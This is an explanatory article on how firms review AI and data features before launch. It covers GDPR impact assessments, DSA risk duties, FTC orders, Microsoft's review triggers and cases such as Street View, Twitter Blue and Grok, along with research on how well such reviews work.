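# Reviewing AI Features Before Launch: What Catches Ethical Failures

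## What a feature review is and what it means to catch a failure

A feature review is a structured check that a company carries out before release to find how a new or changed function in an existing product could harm people. Large technology firms launch thousands of such functions a year. Many now run on AI models, and most are small, such as a summary above an email thread, a suggested reply, or a chatbot inside a messaging app. Laws in the European Union and orders from regulators in the United States require some firms to review these features, and other firms do it by choice. People outside the firms have trouble finding out whether the reviews keep harmful features away from users.

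In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a photo-sharing app adds a button that lets users retouch a picture by typing an instruction. The team spent a few weeks connecting an existing model to a text box. The feature can run without crashing and still cause harm. The app may send photographs of bystanders to an outside server that keeps them. The model may lighten dark skin whenever someone asks for a "professional" portrait. The app may repeatedly prompt teenagers to fix their own faces. A user may ask the model to undress a classmate in a photo.

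Those are ethical failures, which here means harm to users or anyone else through loss of privacy, discrimination, manipulation, danger to children, or sexual or degrading content. A feature that only loses the firm money is a problem for other checks.

The last of the four has already happened on a large scale. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people with a short text prompt. People used Grok to undress children in photographs and put them in sexualised positions. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts at 23,000 or more the number of child sexual abuse images that Grok generated and X spread.

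### The forms a review takes

The most formal kind is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Article 35 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires this written assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk.

In a company privacy or risk review, designated staff examine a planned feature and approve it, approve it with conditions, or reject it. The review's scope can be wider or narrower than a DPIA's, depending on the firm. Some firms add a sensitive-use review, a slower and deeper examination reserved for uses the firm has listed, such as features that affect someone's chance of getting a job. An ethics board is a standing committee, sometimes with outside members, that takes up contested cases and either advises or decides.

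A release test, unlike the other forms of review, measures the working feature. A bad enough result can delay the launch. For the retouch button, a tester might enter a thousand hostile instructions and count how many the model obeys. The other forms work mostly from a description, often before the feature is finished. A reviewer who reads "users can edit photos by text" has to imagine the instruction about the classmate, which a tester can type in.

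### What the law requires before launch

Under Article 35(7) of the GDPR, a DPIA must contain at least four things:

1. a systematic description of the planned processing and its purposes;
2. an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
3. an assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of the people whose data the firm will use;
4. the measures the firm plans to take against those risks, including safeguards and security.

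For the retouch button, the first item would cover where the photographs go and how long they stay there, and the second would cover whether the firm needs to keep them at all. The list doesn't require the firm to try the feature out. The fourth item is a plan, which a firm can finish before it builds any safeguards. The same article does require the firm to check later, at least when the risk changes, whether it is processing data as the assessment described. It also requires firms to seek the views of the people affected, but only "where appropriate".

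Article 36 requires a firm to consult its national data protection authority before it starts processing data if the DPIA indicates a high risk "in the absence of measures" to reduce it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission interprets this narrowly in *Prior Consultation*, saying that a firm must consult where high risks remain after it has applied its safeguards. A literal reading would require consultation for almost every DPIA, since firms write them when a high risk is likely. Under this narrower interpretation, whether the regulator hears about a feature depends on the firm's own judgement of its safeguards. If the authority thinks the processing would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice, can extend that period by six weeks, and may use its enforcement powers.

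These rules still stand at the end of 2026, though the EU is reconsidering parts of the GDPR. Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025 that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws to cut compliance costs. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the member states settled their position on the data protection changes in October 2026, and negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its own. In *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), the EDPB, the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, offers firms an optional common DPIA template.

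Very large platforms have a second duty that extends well beyond personal data. Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) requires them to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and before they deploy any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, or a tenth of its population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox came under these rules in August 2026, which brought the number of companies to 28, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*.

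The Grok case tests this duty. In January, the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an inquiry into, among other things, whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions and sent the Commission its assessment before deploying those functions. In November 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok had assessed its video feed inadequately because it had not properly examined how repeated recommendations could lead users into runs of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, adds that the Commission also found TikTok's countermeasures insufficient. A platform that carries out an assessment can therefore still breach the DSA if the assessment is poor.

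The strictest known review duty in the United States applies only to Facebook. The company accepted it, along with a $5 billion penalty, after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, accused it of breaking an earlier privacy order. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires a privacy review before Facebook implements each new or modified product, service or practice. Where the risk is material, as with products for minors or products that use health or biometric data, staff must also describe in writing the risks, the safeguards, and any known safeguards they rejected, with reasons. Outside assessors examine the whole programme every two years for twenty years, and they may not base their findings mainly on what management tells them. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had violated this order too. Because it is a privacy order,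 staff can comply with it fully without asking whether a feature demeans or discriminates.

The EU's AI Act will also require providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to show that these systems meet the Act's requirements before putting them on the market. But the part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the Act is already law and postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The retouch button probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but it could fall under the EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which Vergnolle notes took effect in early December 2026.

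### Four steps between a flaw and a prevented harm

A review prevents harm only if four things go right in sequence. The flawed feature has to reach a substantive review (coverage). The review has to name the flaw (detection). The firm has to fix the feature, delay it or cancel it (action). And the remedy has to hold once people are using the feature (persistence). The share of seriously flawed features whose harm the process prevents is the product of the four rates:

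coverage × detection × action × persistence = share of flawed features prevented

The figures below are invented, to show the arithmetic on 100 flawed features.

| Step | Share of what? | Invented rate | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | all flawed features | 0.9 | 90 |
| Detection | flawed features that reached a review | 0.6 | 54 |
| Action | flaws that the review named | 0.7 | 38 |
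| Persistence | flaws that the firm acted on | 0.9 | 34 |

About two thirds of the flawed features go on to do harm, even though none of the four rates looks scandalous. Ten are never reviewed. Reviewers examine another 36 and miss the flaw. In 16 cases they name the flaw and the firm launches anyway. The remaining four are caught, meaning that a review names the flaw and the firm acts on it before release, but the fix later fails. With the retouch button, for example, a filter might block undressing instructions at launch and stop working three months later, when the team swaps in a newer model.

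Multiplying the rates gives an exact result, even if the steps influence one another, as long as each rate covers only what passed the step before. Otherwise the result can be badly off. Suppose a firm reports an action rate of 0.7 because product teams accept seven in ten of its reviewers' comments, most of which concern small things such as the wording of a notice. If teams act on only three in ten of the comments that would delay a launch, the rate for serious flaws is 0.3, and the share of harm prevented falls from 34% to 15%.

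Raising coverage can also help less than expected. Suppose the firm reviews everything, raising coverage from 0.9 to 1. The ten extra features are the ones that looked harmless on paper, and reviewers may spot the flaw in only two of them, compared with six in an average ten. Detection then falls from 0.6 to 0.56. The firm prevents 35% of the harm, barely more than before, and pays for many more reviews.

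A firm also can't make up for weak steps by doing one step well. In the invented example, reviewers who caught every flaw would raise the total only to 57%, because the firm would still skip some features, overrule some findings and lose some fixes.

The European cases fit this scheme. If X deployed Grok's image functions with no prior assessment, that was a failure of coverage. The Commission's complaint against TikTok alleges failures of detection and then action. An assessment existed, but in the Commission's view it missed the danger. The FTC's order formally requires 100% coverage but leaves detection to the skill of Facebook's staff.

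The formula is only a crude tally. It gives a flaw that affects a thousand people the same weight as one that affects a hundred million. It also leaves out the downside of delaying harmless features and the benefit of deterrence. When a team drops a bad idea because it knows a review is coming, harm is prevented but no catch is recorded, so a review could do more good than its four rates indicate.

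### Why the evidence is weak

Nobody outside a firm can fill in the table with real numbers. Of the 100 flawed features, outsiders may hear about some of the 66 that did harm, through victims, journalists or regulators, but about almost none of the other 34. Article 35 does not oblige a firm to publish its DPIAs. Even under the FTC order, which demands more record-keeping than most firms would volunteer, Facebook's quarterly review reports go to the chief executive, the assessor and, on request, the agency, but not to the public. The order requires a description of each reviewed product that Facebook "ultimately implemented". This does not cover products that Facebook abandoned after a review, which would be the clearest successes the process could have.

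The figures firms do publish are mostly counts. Microsoft, for example, has reported how many sensitive-use cases it has reviewed. Such a count helps measure coverage only if the reader also knows how many cases should have been reviewed. It doesn't measure how often reviews detected a problem or led to action, which could be never.

Academic research has mostly not filled the gap. In the broadest survey of this research, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) read 161 peer-reviewed studies of how people in companies handle fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns in AI. They started from 45 papers they already knew, searched four computer science databases by keyword, ran further searches in other fields, and followed citations until nothing new turned up. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average.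 Surveys were used in 28 studies and workshops in 26. Three studies used contextual inquiry, which means watching people at their work, and two ran controlled experiments.

Two is a startling figure, but Deng and colleagues admitted only studies that involved industry practitioners, so an experiment in which students looked for harms in a product description would not count. Such experiments can still provide some evidence about detection, though only indirect evidence about detection in a real firm. The review has other limits. Most of the studies concern older, predictive machine learning rather than generative AI, which the retouch button uses. Only nine included participants from Asia. American participants dominate, although the paper gives their share as about 80% of studies in one place and 38% in another. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, which runs its own reviews, and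 all nine have published studies of the kind they were collecting.

Interviews can show some of this, including how a review feels from the inside and what happens to people who object. Practitioners in many of the studies described pushback from leadership when their work would delay a launch, which directly affects whether a review leads to action. Some feared that their own processes were becoming "check-the-box" exercises, completed without any effect on the feature. Deng and colleagues cite older legal scholarship that makes this fear plausible. When a law is vague, firms set up procedures, courts accept those procedures as proof of diligence, and the underlying practice can stay the same. Such a firm has a reason to keep running reviews whether or not they catch anything.

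Interviews can't establish a detection rate, because the people who took part in a review don't know what they missed. Calculating the rate requires knowing how many flaws there were to find. A firm can add a submission with a known flaw to the queue, called a seeded case, and see whether reviewers notice the flaw. Otherwise, it has to wait for harm to occur and trace it back to the review that missed the flaw. Industries such as aviation routinely trace harms back to reviews, but Deng and colleagues observe that AI development has no robust way of doing so.

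## Deciding which launches need a review

A firm that launches thousands of features a year can't examine each one closely, so it sorts them first. Someone on the product team fills in a short form, and the answers determine how much review the feature gets, if any. Mistakes in this sorting, or routing, are hard to notice because a dangerous feature that a team has marked as harmless launches in the same way as the hundreds of truly harmless ones.

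### From registration to a risk level

Routing begins when the team enters the planned launch in a central list, with a description, a date and the name of someone responsible. The team then answers a questionnaire, and a person or a program uses the answers to assign a risk level. The levels might range from the fast path, which has no human reviewer, to a long examination by specialists. If the team changes the feature, it should answer the questions again. The hypothetical retouch button would need rerouting if the team swapped in a newer model, opened the button to younger users or let people share the results publicly, since each change could alter an answer.

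The FTC wrote most of these steps into a 2022 order against Twitter, similar to its Facebook order. The order is an exhibit to X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), in which Twitter's successor asks the FTC to cancel it. Before introducing any new or modified product, service or practice that involves users' personal information, the company must assess the risks. If staff find no material risk, they must describe the product and write down why it poses none. Otherwise they must produce a fourteen-part report that includes any resulting decision. A new way of collecting, using, sharing or deleting the information counts as a new product and requires another assessment.

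The written reason for each decision not to review a launch matters because most launches at most firms will leave the process at that point. Without a written reason, nobody can later tell whether the decision was a careful judgement or a guess.

### Microsoft's triggers and questions

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes how one large firm does this for AI. It has two kinds of review. Generative AI products and features go through a general pre-release review, and uses with potentially grave consequences go to a separate Sensitive Uses team. A case belongs with that team if foreseeable use or misuse of the technology could do any of the following:

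1. seriously affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that ranks patients for access to healthcare might;
2. cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alert in a factory might;
3. restrict or undermine people's human rights, as cameras with computer vision might if they discouraged people from assembling in public.

Microsoft changed its method for the general review in the year to June 2026. Employees now answer a few factual questions, and software directs them to the requirements that match their answers. The company wanted people without expertise in AI risk to be able to classify their own features, and it wanted small launches to have fewer requirements. It also added checks on whether each assessment fits its launch, but it doesn't explain how those checks work or how often they reveal a feature at the wrong level.

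The retouch button shows why the kind of question matters. Suppose the form asks, "What does the feature do, and could it cause harm?" The team writes, "It helps people improve their photos. Low risk." That answer honestly describes what the team built the button for, but nothing in it matches a trigger.

Now suppose the form asks four factual questions instead. Can the feature change a person's body or clothing in a picture? Can users upload pictures of someone else? Can people under 18 use it? Does a picture leave the user's device? The team has to answer yes to all four. (These questions are invented too, as Microsoft's description of its routing doesn't list the real ones.)

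| Microsoft's trigger | Reading the vague answer | Reading the factual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status or life opportunities | No | Probably not, unless the firm promotes the button for job applications |
| Significant injury | No | Yes, since a user could undress a classmate |
| Human rights | No | Arguably, since it alters pictures of people who never agreed |
| Level | General review | Sensitive-use review |

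At Microsoft, the vague answer would presumably still lead to a general review, but at a firm with a fast path, the button could reach the public before anyone outside the team had looked at it.

A second advantage of factual questions is that someone can check the answers. A reviewer who doubts that under-18s are excluded can look at the account rules, but has nothing to look up if the answer is just "low risk". The people answering still have a launch date to meet, though, and a list of questions covers only harms that somebody thought of when writing it. European firms face the same problems in the threshold check for whether they need a DPIA, as does Meta, which uses AI for part of its routing.

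Microsoft's own examples suggest that its three triggers, read literally, don't fully explain which products it sends to sensitive-use review. Copilot Cowork, an assistant that sends emails and schedules meetings from a user's work account, was reviewed because of its "agentic capabilities", meaning that it acts for the user instead of only answering. Copilot Health, which combines users' questions with their health records and data from wearable devices, was reviewed because health information is sensitive. Both decisions look sensible, but a product team reading the triggers literally could have concluded that an email assistant threatens nobody's rights, safety or life chances. Whoever made the decision evidently read the triggers more broadly or applied a rule that isn't on the list.

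Any fixed list will have this problem when a new kind of feature appears. Microsoft partly addresses it with a programme, started in 2025, that examines new capabilities before formal policy covers them. Microsoft's examples are assistants that remember earlier conversations and agents that operate a computer.

### Scores or triggers

A firm can use a risk score instead of triggers. Each answer earns points, and a feature goes to a reviewer if the total reaches a threshold. A feature with one serious risk can still fall below the threshold if its other answers earn few points, even though a score looks more precise than triggers.

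Suppose a form gives zero to three points for each of five things: personal data, audience size, use by children, effect on people's opportunities, and scope for abuse. Features that score eight or more get a human review. A button that sorts a popular photo album by date might score 3 + 3 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 8 and get a review. The retouch button, in a trial with a small audience, might score 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 3 = 7 and take the fast path. It has the highest possible score for abuse, but its small audience keeps the total below eight. Under a trigger rule, the 3 for abuse would be enough to require a review.

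Triggers have a cost too. Suppose each trigger wrongly catches 3% of harmless launches, and the errors are independent. With *n* triggers, the share of harmless launches that go to review needlessly is

1 − 0.97ⁿ

which is about 9% for three triggers and 26% for ten. In a firm with 10,000 launches a year, nearly all of them harmless, ten triggers would produce about 2,600 unnecessary reviews. Reviewers would have less time for each case and might start to miss flaws, so the firm would gain coverage and lose detection.

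A short list of triggers, each tied to checkable facts, therefore seems better than a score for deciding whether a feature needs review. A score can still help decide which waiting cases to review first, because an error there only delays a review.

### What Microsoft's counts leave out

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft counted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, or about 48 a week, and more than 450 sensitive-use cases. The Sensitive Uses team has handled just over 1,900 cases since 2019, so almost a quarter came in that year. More than 30% concerned agents or other forms of autonomy, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers.

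Numbers this large make it hard to argue that the process exists only on paper. But the coverage rate is unknown, because Microsoft doesn't say how many launches should have gone to review. It also describes the 2,500 as cases "submitted" for expert guidance in one place and as releases it "assessed" in another, and some launches could drop out between submission and assessment. It's also unclear whether the 450 are part of the 2,500. The rise in sensitive-use cases could mean that Microsoft finds more of the risky features, builds more of them, or interprets its review triggers more broadly than before.

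In its account of its release decisions, Microsoft doesn't say how many launches were changed, delayed or refused because of a review. It does describe safeguards, such as requiring Cowork to get the user's approval before it sends or modifies anything, unless the original instruction already gave permission. But Microsoft doesn't separate the safeguards that reviewers asked for from those the product team had already planned, so readers can't tell whether the Cowork review changed the product or only confirmed a design that was already sound.

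### Launches that skipped the review or rushed it

A good questionnaire doesn't help when a team launches without filling it in. In an opt-in system, the team has to remember to ask for a review. The alternative is release software that blocks any feature without a completed routing record. Microsoft describes central checks before release but doesn't say whether it is technically possible to release an unregistered feature.

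Google's Street View project relied on someone asking for a review. Its cars photographed streets for Google's maps and also recorded data from the Wi-Fi networks they passed. According to In Compliance Magazine's *FCC proposes fines against Google for “noncompliance”*, the cars collected this data from May 2007 to May 2010, and it reportedly included emails, text messages, passwords and records of people's internet use.

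The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigated and issued its findings in April 2012. Dark Reading's *Google Street View Pursued Wardriving By Design* quotes the agency's conclusion that the WiFi data collection came from "a deliberate software design decision" by one engineer, who worked on Street View part-time. The engineer's design document for the idea included the to-do item "Discuss privacy considerations with Product Counsel", meaning the lawyer assigned to the product. IBTimes UK's *Google Knew StreetView was Snooping on WiFi Data* reported that this discussion did not take place before Google deployed the software.

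Other people could have noticed. TheBlaze (2012) reports that managers of the project told the FCC they hadn't read the document, and a senior manager said he had approved it before the engineer wrote it. Another engineer, who had checked the code line by line for bugs, said he hadn't noticed that it captured the contents of people's communications. eWeek's *Google Street View Controversy Continues to Roil* quotes Graham Cluley, a consultant at the security firm Sophos, who read the FCC's report as showing that the engineer who wrote the document told colleagues in 2007 and 2008 how sensitive the data was and suggested a privacy review.

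The FCC took no enforcement action over the data collection because there was no clear precedent. It proposed a $25,000 penalty because Google had at first failed to cooperate with the investigation, according to a summary by the lawyer David M. Silverman. The engineer invoked his right against self-incrimination and declined to testify, which the agency said left "significant factual questions" open. So the missed conversation with the lawyer is part of the agency's account of events, but the FCC didn't treat it as an offence.

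A technical block might have forced the conversation, but only if the release software had required the lawyer's sign-off. If any manager's approval had been enough, Street View would have passed, because a senior manager had already given his without seeing the document. The data collection was also one function inside a much larger project. If a form had asked for the purpose of Street View, the team would have answered "photographing streets for maps". A question about every kind of data the cars record would have been more likely to reveal the collection.

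#### Twitter Blue

Twitter reviewed its paid verification service, Twitter Blue, in November 2022, but former executives said the company broke its own procedure. Elon Musk had bought Twitter in late October and cut about half the staff on 4 November. The main public account of what followed is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.’s Motion for Protective Order* (2023), a court filing that draws on depositions of former employees. Lea Kissner, the former chief information security officer, testified that Musk insisted on launching the service immediately. Damien Kieran, the former chief privacy officer, recalled that the security and privacy review had not followed the company's software development process because the product team wanted to move so fast. Public Citizen, a campaign group, cites a press report in which an employee said that specialists looked at the risks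 only on the night before the launch.

The reviewers seem to have found the main flaw despite the hurry. Andrew Sayler, the former director of security engineering, testified that his team had recommended ways to stop people from buying verification to impersonate others, and that some of the team's recommendations were not followed. Twitter suspended the service the day after launch, following reports of fake accounts. If his testimony is right, the review caught the flaw but the company didn't act on it. Better routing would not have solved that, though an earlier review would have given the team time to build the protections.

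The testimony also shows how a routing rule can stop working while it is still written down. Kieran said nobody was responsible for about 37% of the company's privacy controls after the firings and layoffs. Kissner said the protections connected with launch reviews had been "effectively dismantled".

This account of Twitter Blue comes from the government's side of a dispute over whether the FTC could go on monitoring the company, not from a court finding. The judge refused to end the monitoring in November 2023, saying the court "lacks the power" to do so, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Twitter, Inc* (2022), a docket page that it has kept updated. The 2022 order gave Twitter 180 days, until 22 November, to set up its review programme. Press reports of the fake accounts date from 12 November at the latest, so Twitter Blue came out before that deadline, and an irregular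 review of it did not necessarily breach this part of the order.

X Corp. says it has never violated the order and points to an outside assessor, FTI Consulting, which found no material noncompliance between May 2023 and May 2025. That period began about six months after the Twitter Blue launch, so the finding is little evidence of whether that launch complied. The company also argues that the order has cost it nearly $17 million and that the reviews duplicate assessments the GDPR already requires.

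If the FTC agrees, X will no longer have to assess every new or modified product under this order. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Budington (2026) argued in *X’s FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected* that a new name should not free the company from its obligations. In July 2026, three senators also urged the FTC to refuse, according to MediaPost's *Senators Urge FTC To Reject Musk Bid To Cancel Ad-Targeting Snafu Order* (2026).

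#### Grok's image functions

In its Grok investigation, opened on 26 January 2026, the European Commission treats a poor risk assessment and a failure to send it a report before deployment as separate matters. A company could carry out an internal assessment and still fail to send the Commission the required report.

The Commission said that the risks "seem to have materialised", referring to harm to users, but when it opened the case it made no finding on what X had assessed beforehand.

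A platform must report before deploying a new function if the function will have a "critical impact" on its risks, and the platform itself is the first to judge whether it will. This is close to asking a product team whether its feature is risky. A factual test, such as whether users can alter photographs of real people, would leave much less room for a convenient answer.

### Blocks and their limits

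A technical block works best against forgetfulness. It would stop a team that had forgotten the privacy discussion, provided the release software required the right approval. It is weaker against an owner who wants to launch tonight, because someone in the firm must be able to lift the block in an emergency, and that person usually reports to the owner. Requiring a name and a reason to lift the block still has some value, because the firm will know afterwards who made the decision.

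A team can also change an AI feature without publishing a new version of the app, by editing the model's written instructions or connecting the app to a newer model on a server. If the block applies only to app releases, neither change will trigger a second routing. The firm has to apply the same block to model and instruction changes, perhaps with a minimum size so that fixing a typo doesn't require a form.

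An opt-in system is cheaper and annoys fewer people, and it may be enough for a small firm where the reviewers know every project. At a firm with thousands of launches, it relies on the teams in the biggest hurry to request a review that would delay them.

### What to record

To measure what share of its launches get reviewed, a firm has to count launches from its release systems, because the review queue omits every launch that never entered it. Suppose the release systems show 1,000 launches in a quarter, and the central list contains 940 of them. Staff sent 100 to a substantive review and completed 85 reviews before the launch date. A firm that counted from the queue would report 100 reviews and miss both the 60 unregistered launches and the 15 reviews that finished too late to stop a harmful launch.

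For each launch, the record should include the questionnaire answers, the name of the person who gave them, the level assigned, and the version of the rules that produced it. It should also include the release date, the date any review ended, every later change that led to a new routing, and the name of anyone who bypassed the process. Launches that get no review need a written reason, as under the Twitter order.

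The firm can use these records to count how many launches reached a review. To measure coverage, which concerns only the seriously flawed launches, it also has to trace each serious flaw it discovers, before or after release, back to how the feature was routed. Suppose it learns of 20 serious flaws in a year. Twelve were in features that had a substantive review before release, five in features on the fast path, two in features that nobody registered, and one in a feature whose review finished after the launch. Coverage is 12 out of 20, or 60%.

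Even that figure is probably too high. Reviewers look for flaws in the features they examine, but unless the firm also audits a random sample of fast-path launches, it learns of flaws in those only when a user complains or a journalist notices.

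## What studies of data protection impact assessments have found

Once a firm sends a feature to review, someone has to write down what could go wrong with it, and in the EU that document is often a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The GDPR has applied to companies, hospitals and public offices since 2018, so researchers have had time to find out whether writing a DPIA changes anything.

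*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) covers 125 empirical papers on EU data protection law published between 1995 and March 2022, only a handful of which examined data protection impact assessments (DPIAs). Researchers had mostly studied what was easy to collect, such as privacy policies on public websites or people's opinions of the law.

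In *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild*, Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues (2024) searched for studies of privacy impact assessments (the broader category that includes DPIAs) in practice and found 45. Of the 30 that contained original research, 28 used qualitative methods such as interviews and case studies, and four used surveys (two did both). Many of the qualitative studies gave too little detail about how the researchers gathered and analysed their data. The 45 studies also reached conflicting conclusions about whether the assessments work. Most of this evidence comes from case studies and expert opinion, which cannot show that the assessments reduced the number of people harmed.

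### Deciding whether to write one

Staff first do a threshold check to decide whether a planned use of data is risky enough to need a DPIA. If they wrongly decide that it isn't, a risky use does not get assessed.

For *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* (2026), Hansen, Runge and colleagues surveyed people who had taken part in DPIAs about how their organisations conduct them. Between 6 March and 1 April 2025, they recruited through professional associations, their own contacts and LinkedIn, received 30 responses, and discarded one that contradicted itself. Of the remaining 29 respondents, 38% were data protection officers (DPOs), the staff who advise an organisation on data protection law and monitor its compliance. In a sample this size, a result of 59% represents 17 people. Even if the sample had been random, which it wasn't, the true share could be anywhere between about 40% and 75%.

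To decide whether a DPIA was needed, 86% of respondents said they used a checklist and 76% used official guidelines. Just over half discussed the case within the team, and 45% left the decision to the DPO. In 7% of organisations, staff skipped this step and wrote a DPIA for everything. The survey can't show how often the other organisations wrongly decided against one.

One such decision did come to light in the first survey of DPIAs by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2020), the regulator for the EU's own institutions. An institution planned to track staff health during the COVID-19 pandemic. Institutions usually wrote a DPIA if a project met at least two criteria on a list. This institution ticked only "sensitive data", which left it one short of that threshold. It answered no, without further explanation, to automated decisions with serious effects and to data about vulnerable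 people. The regulator pointed out that symptoms might automatically bar an employee from the building, and that the household members whose symptoms the institution recorded could include children.

Practitioners describe similar errors. For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 privacy professionals in 17 countries between February and April 2025. A consultant in the United States warned that if a form asks only whether a project uses personal data, people can answer no and avoid the full assessment. The consultant preferred to ask about particular kinds of data, such as names or biometrics. Factual questions are useful in routing for the same reason. A privacy engineer said that someone who doesn't understand the system well enough can fill in the form wrongly in good faith.

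The interview and survey findings often agree, but the two studies aren't fully independent. Both teams include researchers at Karlstad University in Sweden, and both recruited through professional networks in the same months, so they may have reached some of the same people.

### What the assessments miss

The best evidence on detection comes from the EDPS, because it could demand DPIAs and read them. *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* (García Sánchez, 2024) presents the results of the regulator's second survey. The EDPS wrote to 72 institutions, asking most of them for their last two DPIAs and the European Commission, the European Parliament and the Council's secretariat for ten each. It requested only DPIAs where the institution had decided it didn't need to consult the regulator, and it received 79.

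In 37 of the 79, the assessment of risks to people's rights and freedoms was inadequate, although that assessment is the main purpose of a DPIA. Some authors assessed other risks instead, and many relied too much on methods from information security. Some identified a risk to people during the threshold check but left it out of the DPIA, often because the template had no place for it. Others gave a risk a numerical score without explaining where the number came from. The presentation also reports "lots of box-ticking".

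The regulator judged whether each document contained a proper assessment and didn't check whether the system went on to harm anyone, so 37 out of 79 isn't the share of flaws that reviewers miss. The selection may also make DPIAs look worse than they are, because it left out cases where an institution had recognised a serious remaining risk and asked for advice.

A smaller example from the 2020 survey comes closer to a measurement. Institutions sent in 17 finished DPIAs, between five and 55 pages long. Several concerned security cameras on buildings along possible routes of political demonstrations. Cameras there can discourage people from protesting, as the EDPS had already warned in its published guidance, but almost all of these DPIAs left this harm out. This resembles a seeded case because the examiner knew in advance of a harm that the document should include. The number of camera DPIAs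 was small, and the EDPS doesn't give it, so they provide no usable detection rate, but they show that assessors can miss a harm their own regulator has described to them.

The cameras would have this effect even when working exactly as planned, without a hack or leak. Assessors seem to be particularly bad at noticing harms of that kind. Researchers encountered this problem when they tested their own DPIA method with twelve German companies and public bodies. Iwaya and colleagues report that the trials revealed how incomplete the knowledge of the people in charge was. Participants overlooked events outside normal operation, such as the police obtaining the data, and gave low priority to risks to employees. They did better when the researchers asked them to imagine concrete ways someone could be harmed than when the discussion followed abstract goals such as transparency. However, the researchers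 had no independent list of flaws to score the results against.

Who takes part in DPIAs may help explain these omissions. In the survey by Hansen and colleagues, more than four fifths of DPIA teams included a DPO, an IT expert and a specialist in the matter under assessment. Only five respondents (17%) reported including a representative of the people whose data the organisation would use. Of the 79 DPIAs that the EDPS read, three documented any consultation of such representatives. Of the 21 professionals who discussed the subject in interviews, eleven said they rarely or never involved the people affected, and five said they did. Some blamed cost or confidentiality, and one said that clients saw no reason for it.

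For the hypothetical retouch button, the person left unconsulted would be the classmate in the photograph, who may not use the app. Organisations seldom consult such people, and although doing so could plausibly help, none of these studies tested whether it uncovers more flaws.

### From a written risk to a changed product

DPIAs often come too late to change the product, even when they identify a flaw. Wairimu and colleagues interviewed professionals, five of whom said that organisations mostly treat the assessment as an afterthought. One of them said that by the time it is done, things are "more difficult to change".

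Follow-up is also inconsistent. Eleven interviewees discussed how they check that a project team has put the agreed safeguards in place. Six said they followed up, four had little or no view of the implementation or took no part in it, and one relied on negotiated rights to send in independent auditors. A Belgian consultant said clients set the finished document aside and forget it.

Some interviewees described a process that can constrain a project. A privacy manager in Brazil sends any high risk that a team can't fix in time to senior leadership, who must formally accept it. A head of privacy in Poland blocks the activity if the risks are too high. At another Brazilian organisation, projects may go ahead while staff are still working on the safeguards, so users can encounter a flaw before it is fixed. No interviewee gave figures for how many launches had been stopped or changed.

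The EDPS found similar variety in the 79 DPIAs, 45 of which documented some input from the DPO. That input was fruitful in several cases, but in others the institution ignored the DPO or overruled the advice, which would count as an override if the project then went ahead. One DPIA referred to "possible measures" without identifying any.

Respondents to the 2025 survey could name up to three main challenges. The most common were the complexity of the data processing (79%) and lack of time (59%). Far fewer chose lack of expertise (24%) or budget (14%). A firm that gives its staff too little time for the assessment is unlikely to give them time to redesign the feature afterwards.

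Even so, more than half of the respondents rated their organisation's DPIAs as good or very good, 38% rated them as acceptable, and only one person rated them as poor. These were self-assessments, and the survey measured no outcomes to check them against. It's also unclear what respondents meant by "good". Of the 26 interviewees, twelve had no explicit criterion for a good DPIA, and nine judged it by whether it was complete, a test that a box-ticking DPIA easily passes.

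### Keeping the assessment up to date

Persistence is the step with the least evidence. In the survey, 59% of respondents said their organisation reviews a DPIA after a change to the process it covers, and 52% after a change to the information system. At least once a year, 55% review it, while 7% never do. Hansen and colleagues note that on a strict reading of the GDPR, the 41% who don't review after a change in the process would be breaking the law. That reading is probably too harsh, since the duty applies when the risk changes, and many changes don't affect the risk. But somebody has to look at each change to know whether it does. Otherwise nobody will check whether, for example, the retouch button's filter still works with a newer model.

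None of these studies measured how often a safeguard promised in a DPIA was still working a year later. Reviewing the document wouldn't show this either, because staff can update the model's name and the date on the cover without testing the model against any hostile instructions.

Outsiders can rarely check DPIAs, because only 7% of respondents said their organisation publishes them. Another 41% said their organisation shares them with outsiders on request, but people can only request a DPIA if they know it exists.

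### The argument that DPIAs are only symbols

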